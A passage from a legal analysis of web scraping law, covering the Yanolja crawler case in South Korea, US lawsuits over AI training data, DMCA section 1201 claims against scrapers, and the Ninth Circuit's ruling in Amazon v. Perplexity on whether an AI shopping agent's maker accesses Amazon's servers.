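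Website owners can also sue. China Daily's *Shenzhen Goome Technology Co., Ltd. v. Wuhan Yuanguang Science & Technology Co* (2019) summarises a civil case in which a court held that using a crawler to take a company's data for a similar business was unfair competition. In August 2025 the Supreme People's Court issued its first guiding cases on data rights, which lower courts are expected to follow. The cases cover unauthorized data collection and unfair competition, according to CMS's *China’s Supreme Court releases six Guiding Cases on data rights*.

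### South Korea: the Yanolja case

Yanolja and Yeogi Eottae are rival South Korean apps for booking hotels and motels. In January 2016 a developer at Yeogi Eottae worked out the server address and commands that Yanolja's app used to request information, then wrote a crawler that sent those commands directly. Colleagues used it to copy the names, addresses, room types and prices of Yanolja's partner hotels, and later to check every hour which rooms had sold. Yanolja noticed the traffic in August and blocked the crawler's IP address, but another Yeogi Eottae employee changed the address and the copying continued. Prosecutors counted 15,945,090 requests between June 1 and October 3.

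Prosecutors charged Yeogi Eottae's founder, Shim Myung-seop, and several employees with network intrusion, unlawful copying of a database and obstruction of business. The Seoul Central District Court convicted them on all three charges in February 2020. An appeal court acquitted them on all charges in January 2021, and the Supreme Court dismissed the prosecutors' appeal on May 12, 2022, as Choi reported in *Supreme Court Confirms Not Guilty Verdict for Former CEO of Yeogi Eottae*. The fullest account of the reasoning is *웹 크롤링을 통한 데이터 수집행위에 대한 형사법적 문제 검토*, by Jang (장), a judge in Busan.

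**Network intrusion.** South Korea's Network Act forbids entering an information network without authority or beyond the authority given, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won. According to the headnotes in the Supreme Court of Korea's *Korean Supreme Court Reports* (2022), the service provider decides who has authority, but courts must infer that decision from circumstances that outsiders can see, such as protective measures and terms of use.

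Yanolja had not published the server's address, but anyone could find it with a common program that records network traffic. The server responded to both members and non-members. Yanolja's terms prohibited commercial use of its information, which the judges saw as a limit on use, not access. Justice Barrett made much the same distinction in Van Buren. The terms also prohibited automated programs that overloaded the server, but that clause bound only members.

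The block on the crawler's IP address is the weak point in this reasoning. Yanolja had used it to tell this particular visitor to stay out, and the visitor plainly noticed. Jang's summary of the judges' reasons does not mention the block. He describes it in his own account of the facts, but also writes that Yanolja had taken no protective measures, pointing out that it used neither encryption nor robots.txt. A later court could decide that evading a block shows intrusion without contradicting the Supreme Court on open servers.

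South Korea has a database right much like the EU's, which lets the maker stop others copying all or a substantial part of a database. Repeated copying of small parts also counts if it conflicts with the normal use of the database or unfairly harms its maker. The Supreme Court held that these small copies must add up to the equivalent of a substantial part. Judges must compare the amount copied with the whole database and consider how much the maker invested in compiling or updating the copied part, regardless of the value of the individual facts.

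Prosecutors alleged 264 rounds of copying, each taking between three and nine of the database's 50 or so types of information. Most of the copied information was already well known or visible in Yanolja's app, and there was no evidence of what Yanolja had done to keep the database up to date. The charge therefore failed largely for lack of proof. Jang notes that lower courts had found infringement in earlier disputes between competitors over crawled data, so a site owner with good records of its investment might still succeed.

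**Obstruction of business.** The Criminal Code punishes anyone who obstructs a business by disrupting its data processing, whether by entering false information or improper commands into a computer or by other means. The Supreme Court held that the disruption must actually happen. Yanolja's app limited searches to 30 kilometres, but the crawler asked for every hotel within 1,000 kilometres, which covers the whole country. Prosecutors argued that this was an improper command, and that up to 90 requests per second had disrupted the server. The appeal judges thought the evidence insufficient, and the Supreme Court agreed. Jang considers the command proper because the server existed to supply hotel information and had no distance limit of its own, and thinks extra traffic is not a disruption while the server still works.

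In a separate civil case, the Seoul High Court held that Yeogi Eottae had competed unfairly, and the company had to pay Yanolja 1 billion won. Asia Economy's *The Story Behind ‘Yanolja’ Losing 1 Billion Won to ‘Yogi-otte’* reports that Yeogi Eottae had valued the data at about 174,000 won, the price of a CD listing the country's accommodation businesses. Jang thinks civil remedies of this kind should come before criminal ones in scraping disputes.

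### Barriers, strain and competition

Whether a scraper competed with the site's owner made little difference to criminal guilt. The staff of Yeogi Eottae, a direct rival, were acquitted, while the Okazaki engineer, who had no competing business, spent nearly three weeks in custody. In the civil cases, competition was the basis for liability.

Strain on the server explains the Okazaki arrest and the convictions over the residence-permit site, but that strain depends as much on the site as on the crawler. Yeogi Eottae averaged about 128,000 requests a day, more than 50 times as many as the engineer in the Okazaki case, but Yanolja's server handled the load. Taiwan's offence of taking electromagnetic records also requires proof of damage to the public or another person.

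Shengpin was convicted because it evaded a barrier, which helps explain why the South Korean case ended differently. The scrapers in both cases imitated an app to get data from its server, and both changed IP addresses. But ByteDance's server checked the identity of each requester, whereas Yanolja's responded to every request, so Shengpin might have been convicted in South Korea too.

None of these prosecutions concerned data for an AI model, but the same rules would apply to a developer's crawler. For crawl A, which copies open pages without any objection, the main danger is overloading a fragile server. Copying the motorcycle forum's 100,000 pages takes three times as many requests as led to the Okazaki arrest. In crawl B, the forum's letter would not count as a technical means in China. In Japan, it would make it harder for the developer to claim that it did not know of any disruption.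 South Korean judges might treat the letter as a visible sign that the forum had withdrawn permission, an issue that did not come up in Yanolja's case.

Crawl C is the most dangerous crawl in China. It is also risky in South Korea, where a CAPTCHA shown to every visitor looks like the protective measure that Yanolja lacked. The outcome for Crawl D, which uses an account whose terms forbid scraping, is harder to predict in South Korea. The developer is a member, so it could not deny that the terms bind it. It would have to argue that the ban limits what members may do with the threads, not their right to open them.

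## 2023 to 2026: US claims against AI scraping move from hacking law to copyright law

In August 2021, researchers at Stanford University published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, a report on large AI models that are trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. A short passage predicted that developers' ability to enlarge their training sets by scraping would depend on how courts interpreted terms of service and, notably, the CFAA. The prediction was reasonable, since the Ninth Circuit had not yet issued its second ruling in hiQ. Terms of service did become important in the lawsuits that followed, but the CFAA did not. Plaintiffs withdrew their hacking claims, lost them or never made them. Since late 2025, people who object to how AI companies access web pages have relied mainly on a section of copyright law.

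### Hacking claims against OpenAI and Meta

In June 2023, anonymous plaintiffs filed a proposed class action against OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in San Francisco. They alleged that OpenAI had scraped personal information from across the web to train its models and had collected data from ChatGPT users. They brought more than a dozen claims, including one under the CFAA. The plaintiffs withdrew the case that September, before any ruling.

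Another group had by then filed a similar complaint that also included a CFAA claim. In May 2024, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the complaint, which was about 200 pages long, and allowed the plaintiffs to file a shorter one. He found that so much of it was about policy grievances that he could hardly tell whether the legal claims were adequate. Neither case produced a ruling on whether scraping the web for training data is unauthorized access.

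The novelist Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta for copyright infringement in 2023. In early 2025, after learning that Meta had downloaded their books from pirate libraries, they added a claim under California's computer crime statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. Judge Chhabria dismissed that claim in March 2025. The authors alleged that Meta had taken their data, in the form of their books, but not that it had entered their computers. That made it in substance a copyright claim, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims of that kind.

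Most people who object to AI training would face the same difficulty, because hacking law protects computers. An author whose novel is in a pirate library, or a member whose posts are on a forum, usually cannot show that the developer entered a computer of their own. The website's owner can, but must also prove loss. In March 2024 Judge Breyer, who had ruled against 3Taps in 2013, dismissed a CFAA claim by the social network X against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had collected data for reports critical of the site. X's main loss was the cost of investigating, and Breyer held that this was not the technological harm described in Van Buren.

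Website owners outside the AI industry have had similar results. Famous Birthdays, a celebrity-biography site, sued an influencer-marketing company for scraping. The judge dismissed its claims under California's computer crime statute but let its copyright claims continue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Famous Birthdays Website Drops Data-Scraping, Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). The two sides ended the case in April 2026.

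### Bright Data and the limits of terms of service

Bright Data, an Israeli company, sells scraped datasets, scraping tools and access to proxy servers, which relay a customer's requests from other IP addresses. Meta and X each sued it in 2023 for scraping their sites. Their original complaints relied mainly on their terms of service and included no hacking claims.

Meta had found Bright Data selling a dataset of 615 million Instagram records for $860,000. Bright Data had used Facebook and Instagram accounts for advertising, and it accepted that Meta's terms bound it while it held them. When Meta demanded that Bright Data stop scraping, the company closed the accounts, announced that it rejected the terms and kept scraping without logging in.

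In January 2024, Judge Edward Chen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who had handled the hiQ case, ruled for Bright Data in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024). He found no evidence that Bright Data had ever scraped while logged in. He held that Meta's terms, which governed a person's "use" of its products, did not prohibit logged-out scraping of public pages, even during the period when Bright Data had accounts.

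Meta had also argued that a company willing to defeat CAPTCHAs had probably got behind the login as well. Chen distinguished the two, repeating a view he had taken from Orin Kerr in 2017 that a password limits access to particular people while a CAPTCHA only slows visitors down. On that view, a program that gets past a CAPTCHA on an otherwise public page does not enter "without authorization". Chen was deciding a contract dispute, so his remark does not settle what the CFAA means, but it favours the scraper and is the most direct answer a judge has given to the question that hiQ left open for crawl C.

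X's terms were broader than Meta's because X wrote them to bind anyone who viewed the site. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, decided on May 9, 2024, Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that the terms bound Bright Data even when it was logged out, because the company knew the terms. But he considered X's claims about access to its servers separately from its claims about the copying and sale of data, and dismissed both.

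The access claims failed because X had not described any real harm to its servers. The copying claims failed because they conflicted with the federal Copyright Act, a reason that matters much more to AI developers. Under X's terms, users own what they post and give X a non-exclusive licence, which lets X use the posts but not stop others from using them. X claimed that right for itself in a separate clause against scraping. Alsup held that this took from users the decision about who may copy their posts, prevented copying that the law would allow as fair use, and restricted the copying of facts, which nobody can own.

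X wanted an owner's power to exclude others, but it had not asked its users for ownership or an exclusive licence. Alsup suggested that this was because doing so would endanger the legal protections that shield social media companies from liability for what their users post.

The motorcycle forum is in much the same position as X. If its members own their threads and the forum has only a non-exclusive licence, under Alsup's reasoning it cannot use its terms to recover for copying of those threads. The members could sue for copyright infringement, but each owns only a few posts and would normally have to register them first. Davis Polk (2024), a law firm, warned that the reasoning could apply to any contract term that limits the use of data a company does not own, including a ban on AI training.

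The ruling comes from one trial judge, and other courts may not follow it. Copyright law expressly overrides certain state laws, but the Ninth Circuit has often let contract claims survive that clause. According to *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, Alsup avoided those precedents by asking whether X's terms undercut federal policy, an approach courts have rarely applied to website terms. The post welcomes the ruling.

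X returned with new lawyers and a better account of the harm. It alleged that scrapers made up only 3 to 5% of its total traffic, but 10 to 20% at some moments and 99% of the requests to certain parts of the site. It said they caused server failures and forced it to buy extra capacity costing more than $100 million a year. X also alleged that most of its content was now behind a login, and that anyone scraping on Bright Data's scale had to use fake accounts. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, Alsup (2024) let the access claims go ahead that November but again refused the copying claims. He compared X to a historian who fills a book with other people's quotations and plain facts. If a rival breaks in to read the manuscript, the historian may have a claim over the break-in, but not over the reuse of the quotations and facts.

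The November order also let X add claims under the CFAA, California's computer crime statute and anti-circumvention law. Alsup did not decide whether the new claims were sound, because Bright Data had saved its objections for later. The CFAA returned to the case once X alleged fake accounts, which fits the pattern of LinkedIn's lawsuits.

### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court on June 4, 2025. ZwillGen's *How Artificial Intelligence is Shaping Web Scraping Litigation* (2026) lists five claims: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels, interference with Reddit's contracts, and unfair competition. Reddit alleged that Anthropic had refused a licence like those Google and OpenAI had bought, and had kept taking posts to train its models. Ropes & Gray add that Anthropic allegedly used an interface reserved for licensees, ignored robots.txt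 and got around limits on requests from a single IP address.

Those allegations resemble a CFAA complaint, but Reddit did not make a CFAA claim. One likely reason is that a federal claim would have let Anthropic move the case to the federal court in San Francisco, where Alsup had ruled against X. That cannot be the only reason, because Reddit also left out California's computer crime statute, a state law that would not have let Anthropic move the case. The simplest explanation is that anyone with a browser can read much of Reddit, and after hiQ a hacking claim over open pages was likely to lose.

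Anthropic moved the case to federal court anyway, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. In September 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court. She found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement, citing an alleged 100,000 visits by its bots (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). That finding helps Reddit, but she was deciding which court should hear the case, so Anthropic can still contest the claims themselves. It can also argue again that copyright law overrides them, this time in state court, where Alsup's ruling is not binding.

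### Section 1201 and the act of access

Congress passed section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998 to protect DVDs, e-books and software from piracy. It forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumventing means decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if, in its ordinary operation, a person has to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. Separate provisions forbid making or selling tools for circumvention.

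ZwillGen discusses the new lawsuits under the heading "CFAA by Another Name?" The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and the copyright law used in these suits cover similar conduct, but they require plaintiffs to prove different things.

| | CFAA, section 1030(a)(2)(C) | Section 1201(a)(1) |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | A computer | A copyrighted work |
| Whose permission counts | The computer owner's | The copyright owner's |
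| Technical measure | Not mentioned, and courts disagree | Required |
| Harm needed for a lawsuit | Normally a $5,000 loss within a year | Any injury |
| Money | Usually economic losses only | Actual losses and the defendant's profits, or $200 to $2,500 for each act |
| Maximum prison term, first offence | One year, or five if done for commercial advantage or financial gain | Five years, if wilful and for commercial advantage or financial gain |

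Section 1204 sets the prison term for circumvention, allows a fine of up to $500,000 for a first offence, and doubles both maximums for a later one. An engineer who knowingly defeats an access control for a commercial AI developer could therefore face as long a sentence as under the CFAA. Nonprofit libraries, archives and educational institutions are exempt from these penalties. The lawsuits over AI data have all been civil, however, and circumvention claims attract plaintiffs because they require no $5,000 loss and allow a fixed sum for each act.

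Courts disagree about whether the circumvention must have some connection to copyright infringement. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, doesn't require one, so a developer there would have to defend how it got the pages separately from how it used them. Some other courts do require a connection, and there a developer could argue that it isn't liable for circumvention if its training was fair use.

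### The robots.txt ruling

The publisher Ziff Davis, which owns the news site Mashable, tried to apply section 1201 to robots.txt. It alleged that OpenAI had circumvented its robots.txt files by ignoring their instructions to keep GPTBot out. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed that claim for two reasons, according to law.co.il's *U.S. Courts Step-In to Rule on Digital Copyright*. First, robots.txt does not control access, any more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn, because a crawler needs no information or process to reach the page. Second, even if it did, ignoring an instruction is not circumvention, which means disabling or getting through something, as in breaking and entering. Ziff Davis's other claims, including one for contributory copyright infringement, went ahead.

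Stein's reasoning is also relevant to paywalls that exist only as a script in the reader's browser. A crawler that never runs the script disables nothing, and it already has the text by the time the script would have started. A publisher could argue that the crawler avoided the paywall, since the statute does use the word "avoid", but Stein's comparison with breaking and entering makes that argument harder to accept.

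### SerpApi, Google and Reddit

SerpApi, a company of about 42 people, sends Google automated searches disguised as those of ordinary users and sells the results. Its customers include Nvidia, Uber, Adobe and Perplexity, an AI company whose product answers questions using current web pages. Google tries to block such searches with a system called SearchGuard, which sends the browser a small program to run when a search comes from an unrecognised source. A normal browser runs the program and returns the expected information without the user noticing. Software that sends searches in bulk usually cannot do this, so it gets no results.

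Reddit sued SerpApi, Perplexity and others in New York in October 2025. Google sued SerpApi in California two months later. Both suits relied on section 1201 and accused SerpApi of defeating SearchGuard, but the courts reached opposite results in July 2026.

Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's complaint on July 20. Google had not claimed copyright in its search results, and said only that they often came with a panel that might contain images licensed from other companies. She held that section 1201 did not apply to results pages that contained nothing copyrighted, and dismissed that part of the claim for good. On the licensed images, PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* explains that Google had alleged no facts showing that SearchGuard operated with the image owners' authority. The judge let Google try again on that point.

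Less than two weeks later, the New York judge let most of Reddit's case continue. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) gives the fullest summary. SerpApi and Perplexity argued that a barrier cannot control access to something that any human can read. The judge disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents. Reddit did not need to own the posts to sue, because section 1203 lets "any person injured" bring a claim. Reddit also had tens of thousands of posts of its own.

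Reddit had the authority that Google lacked, because its users had granted it rights in their posts through the user agreement, and its contract with Google required Google to protect Reddit's content from unauthorized access. The judge held that a copyright owner need only authorize access controls in general, not the particular one that the scraper defeated.

The judge also found that Perplexity might itself have circumvented SearchGuard, since it allegedly set the terms of the searches and ran them through SerpApi's tool. An AI developer that uses a supplier's tool therefore cannot assume that only the supplier is liable. A developer that only downloads a finished dataset has a better defence, as it does under hacking law.

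Reddit lost its claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition, which the judge held were copyright claims in substance. Reddit is making claims with the same names against Anthropic, which helps explain why the two sides argued for more than a year over which court should hear that case.

Google amended its complaint in August to add its licensing terms, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*, and dropped its theories about Shopping and Maps. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed what remained on November 9, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026), and gave Google until November 30 to amend again. Reddit's suit was still pending in November, when Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit* reported that Perplexity had given up trying to hire Proskauer, the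 firm that defended Bright Data, because Proskauer had once represented Reddit.

The two judges did not contradict each other on the main legal question. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Google had not connected its test for bots to anybody's copyright, leaving open the possibility that such a test could be an access control. Both judges were ruling on complaints, so they had to assume that the plaintiff's facts were true. Reddit still has to prove that SearchGuard worked as alleged and that SerpApi defeated it.

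Plaintiffs have since applied Section 1201 more directly to model training. YouTube creators sued Nvidia in November 2025, and later Snap and Meta, alleging that the companies bypassed YouTube's barriers to copy videos for training. The creators own their videos, so they avoid part of Google's difficulty, but they will have to show that they authorized YouTube to put up the barriers, which belong to YouTube. An older case may decide how strong such claims are. Yout, a service that lets people save recordings from YouTube, has asked the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, to rule on what counts as an access control and as circumvention. The court heard argument in February 2024 and had not ruled two years later.

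### The case for these claims and the case against

LinkedIn warned in the hiQ litigation that sites would put public pages behind passwords if they could not keep scrapers out. Section 1201 offers them an alternative. The motorcycle forum could leave its threads public and still have a legal remedy against a program that defeats its CAPTCHA. Reddit also argues that scraping harms its users, who can delete their posts about addiction, trauma or their health but not the copies SerpApi has already made and sold. The New York judge took that harm seriously and also accepted that SerpApi may have cost Reddit a sale, because Perplexity had no reason to buy a licence while it could get the posts through a scraper.

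Critics answer that a law against piracy should not decide who may read a public page. Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) made this argument against Reddit, and its editor, Mike Masnick, repeated it when Google lost in July. He notes that companies have already used section 1201 against makers of printer ink and garage door openers, in disputes that had little to do with copyright, and that Google built its own business on scraping other people's sites. He expects the new claims to lead to charges for access to the open web that are meant for AI companies but shut out everyone else too. A journalist or researcher who uses a scraper gets past the same CAPTCHA as Perplexity.

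The wording of section 1201 partly addresses this objection. The section covers only copyrighted works, so Google could not use it to protect results pages that contained nothing copyrighted. It also requires the copyright owner's authority, which Google failed to show for the licensed images in its first complaint. But the New York ruling makes authority easy to obtain. If a user agreement is enough, almost any site that hosts other people's writing can put up a CAPTCHA and sue whoever bypasses it. That would give X much of the control over copying its users' posts that Alsup refused it. Alsup's three objections apply here too, because the user has not decided to exclude the scraper, the copying may be fair use, and the posts are full of facts. The New York judge's reading fits the statute's wording, but the critics are right about its effect.

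Website owners have an advantage in these disputes. McCarthy (2025), in *Catching Up on the Heavyweight Scraping Battle Between X and Bright Data*, observes that a scraper usually has to defeat every claim against it, while the site needs only one that persuades the judge to order the scraping to stop. He says the favoured claim has shifted from trespass to the CFAA, then to contract and now to section 1201.

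### The four crawls under section 1201

Crawls A and B do not violate section 1201. The forum's threads are open in both, so the developer has no measure to circumvent. The letter in crawl B is a clearer refusal than robots.txt, but it does not control access to the threads.

Crawl C is the one whose legal risk changes under section 1201. Chen's remarks about CAPTCHAs suggest that a developer in California might avoid liability under the CFAA. Under section 1201, the same CAPTCHA looks like an access control, because a visitor has to supply a solution before the server sends the page. The forum also has a stronger claim than Google. Its threads are mostly original writing, and a clause in its terms by which members authorize it to control access would probably satisfy the New York judge. If a court treated each of the 100,000 pages as a separate act of circumvention, the minimum award would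 be $20 million and the maximum $250 million. The developer would argue that it circumvented the CAPTCHA only when it solved one, perhaps a few hundred times.

The address block in crawl C is a weaker basis for a claim. Most visitors do nothing to get past it, so it is hard to argue that reaching the threads requires information or a process. But in its complaint, Reddit treats rotating addresses as part of how SerpApi got past SearchGuard, and a court may well see a block and a CAPTCHA together as one system.

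In crawl D, the login is clearly an access control, but the developer uses a password that the forum issued to it. A federal court in New York held in 2004 that a company that used somebody else's valid password had not circumvented anything, because it had bypassed the need for permission and left the technical measure intact. Other courts have disagreed. A developer with its own account has a stronger argument than that company had, and Stein's view that ignoring an instruction is not circumvention supports it. The forum would do better to sue for breach of the terms that the developer accepted. In California, Alsup's ruling might then apply, and the forum would have to show that the crawler harmed its server. That is difficult when the crawler sent one request per second for 28 hours.

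## 2025 to 2026: AI agents, model outputs and the question of who accesses a computer

In most of the disputes described so far, the parties argued about permission, and there was little doubt about who had accessed the website's computers. AI agents make it harder to determine who did. An agent is a program, built on an AI model, that browses or buys things on a user's instructions, so the user, the user's computer and an AI company all play a part in each visit. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit had to decide which of them had accessed Amazon's servers.

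### Comet and Amazon's complaint

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own machine. Comet has an optional AI agent, which the court called the Assistant. When a user who is logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to find a cheap kettle, it takes a screenshot of the browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which analyse it and return an instruction, such as to open a product page. The browser opens the page, the Assistant takes another screenshot, and the cycle repeats. As Ropes & Gray explain, the user's browser communicates with Amazon throughout, and Perplexity's servers never do so directly.

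Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store. Browsers send websites a short text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the browser. Perplexity declined to use one that would reveal when the Assistant was active, so Amazon could not easily tell the Assistant from a human shopper using Chrome. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' private accounts. Amazon alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that evaded the barrier.

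Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September. In a formal letter on October 31, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon cited the CFAA and California's computer crime statute and told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Chrome. Amazon sued under both laws in November.

The facts resembled those of Power Ventures, in which Facebook's users had let another company into their accounts, but that company ignored Facebook's letter and evaded its block. Perplexity could not rely on hiQ either, because the accounts were behind a login.

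Amazon also argued that criminals could hijack the Assistant and steal customers' data. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising and its own AI products from a competitor. Courthouse News quotes Perplexity as saying that "AI agents don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon's pages. Amazon may have had both a real security concern and a commercial reason to raise it.

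### The injunction of March 2026

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorized Perplexity's access, even if customers had. Her ruling followed the rule in Power Ventures, which no court had applied to AI agents before, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

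The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's protected systems, and from using or creating Amazon accounts for that purpose. Perplexity also had to destroy the data it had obtained and certify that it had complied. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that Chesney refused to suspend the order during an appeal but gave Perplexity a seven-day grace period. According to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026), the Ninth Circuit then suspended the order, so Comet could keep shopping while the judges considered the case.

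Chesney's order was short and included little about how the Assistant worked. The appeal depended on whether Perplexity was the one accessing the computers. If it was, her conclusion followed easily from Power Ventures.

### The Ninth Circuit's decision of August 4, 2026

Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Eric Tung and by John Hinderaker, a district judge sitting with the court. They vacated the injunction, holding that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls the decision the first federal appeals court ruling on how the CFAA applies to AI agents.

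Smith began with the statute, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. "Whoever" covers individuals and companies. The Assistant is neither, so Smith called it "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". He took the meaning of access from Van Buren, where the Supreme Court described it as entering a computer system or a part of one. Because the user's browser sent every request that reached Amazon, Smith concluded that the user had entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity did not enter them by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

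The judges concluded that Power Ventures did not control the case because that opinion was mostly about authorization and had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers. Power's own systems had also caused messages to be sent on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The judges compared Perplexity with BrandTotal, a company whose browser extension collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. In 2022 a trial judge had declined to treat that as access to Meta's servers. Smith accepted that the Assistant did more than BrandTotal's passive extension, but he thought the important similarity was that neither company's servers communicated with the website.

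SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026) explains that the judges then turned to the rule of lenity, which the Ninth Circuit had also cited in hiQ. Holding Perplexity liable would have required a novel interpretation of the statute, far from its purpose of preventing hacking. It might also have exposed customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity enter Amazon's servers. The judges doubted that Congress meant to criminalize shopping with an AI browser.

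Amazon's claim under California's statute failed for the same reason, although that law is worded more broadly. It covers anyone who accesses a computer or causes one to be accessed, and it defines access to include causing input to a computer. The judges thought the user was still the relevant person. This is the least convincing part of the opinion, because two people can cause the same event. A user who asks for a kettle causes Amazon's server to receive a request, but on an ordinary reading, so does the company whose software decides which page to open.

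Amazon also did badly on the other requirements for an injunction. It argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the judges expected customers to blame the Assistant, since the customers had chosen to use it. The judges found the evidence of security risks limited and thought an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

### Whether control or location should decide

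At the hearing, Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Stockopedia reports that he thought much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. His description would have favoured Amazon, because the court had used the example of a friend with a borrowed key against Power Ventures. On the view the judges finally took, Perplexity is more like an adviser who tells a bank customer by telephone which box to open. The customer enters the bank and the adviser does not, whether or not the bank dislikes him.

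The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the browser maker Mozilla, the AI research group EleutherAI and two other organisations supported Perplexity on this point in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). EFF welcomed the ruling on the day it appeared, and Crocker (2026), in *Appeals Court Agrees with EFF that Building a Web Browser Doesn’t Violate the CFAA*, called the court's reading a "commonsense technical interpretation". EFF argues that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. The argument is strong for an ordinary browser. Google wrote Chrome, but few people would say that Google accesses a bank's computers whenever a customer uses Chrome to check a balance.

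Amazon replied that the Assistant makes choices an ordinary browser leaves to its user. In its request for a rehearing, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon described a user who types "order paper towels" without naming a shop. Perplexity's system then chooses Amazon, presents the user's stored password and clicks through the secured pages. Amazon wrote that "Perplexity made all the decisions and took all the actions."

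This is a better argument than the opinion acknowledged. Calling the Assistant a tool establishes that the software cannot be the defendant, but not whose tool it is. The location of the computer that sends the request cannot always settle that either. A criminal who secretly takes over someone's laptop and uses it to break into a bank's computers has plainly accessed them, even though every request came from the laptop. That case must differ from the Assistant's because the laptop's owner did not choose the visit. If the owner's choice matters, a user who asks the Assistant only for paper towels is a harder case than one who asks it to shop on Amazon.

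But the paper towels example does not prove that Perplexity was the only visitor. The user installed Comet, turned on the Assistant, let it use an Amazon password and asked it to buy something. People often let an assistant choose the shop, and the purchase is still theirs. The judges' concern about customers is also understandable, because under Amazon's theory, whether ordinary shopping is lawful would depend on letters between two companies.

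The judges limited their ruling, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). On an early record, they decided only what access meant under the hacking statutes and did not consider whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* notes that an AI company might count as the visitor if it had more control over the agent or if its servers communicated directly with the website.

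A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, the law professor who hosts McCarthy's post on his blog, asks whether Amazon could instead bring hacking claims against Perplexity's users. Such claims would usually be weak, because a customer with a valid password may enter the account, and after Van Buren a ban on using an agent there looks like a rule about how to use permitted access. A claim would be stronger if Amazon closed the account and the customer opened another, because Amazon would then have withdrawn that customer's permission to access its computers.

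### The rehearing request and Amazon's new complaint

On August 18, Amazon asked the court to rehear the case before a panel of 11 judges, which could have overruled the three who had ruled. According to MLex (2026), it argued that the three judges had failed to defer to Chesney's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to exclude Comet and left the August ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

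The lawsuit continued before Chesney. On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit with a statement inconsistent with how the servers operated. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, writes that Amazon was now relying on contract law rather than hacking law. The accusation could still affect the hacking claims, because the August ruling depended on the finding that Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon. If evidence showed that they did, Chesney would not be bound to reach the same result.

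That weekend Amazon had also blocked Muse, an AI agent made by Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorized agent was violating the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Amazon addressed the message to the customer, whom the Ninth Circuit had identified as the person accessing the site. Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' passwords. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords, which it keeps in secure storage.

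### What the ruling means for collecting data

The August ruling favoured Perplexity because someone other than Perplexity had opened the pages. Whether an AI developer can make the same argument depends on how it collects its data.

| Method of collection | Who chooses the pages | Whose computer contacts the site | Who probably accesses the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the user's own browser | The user sets the task and the AI company's model picks the steps | The user's | The user |
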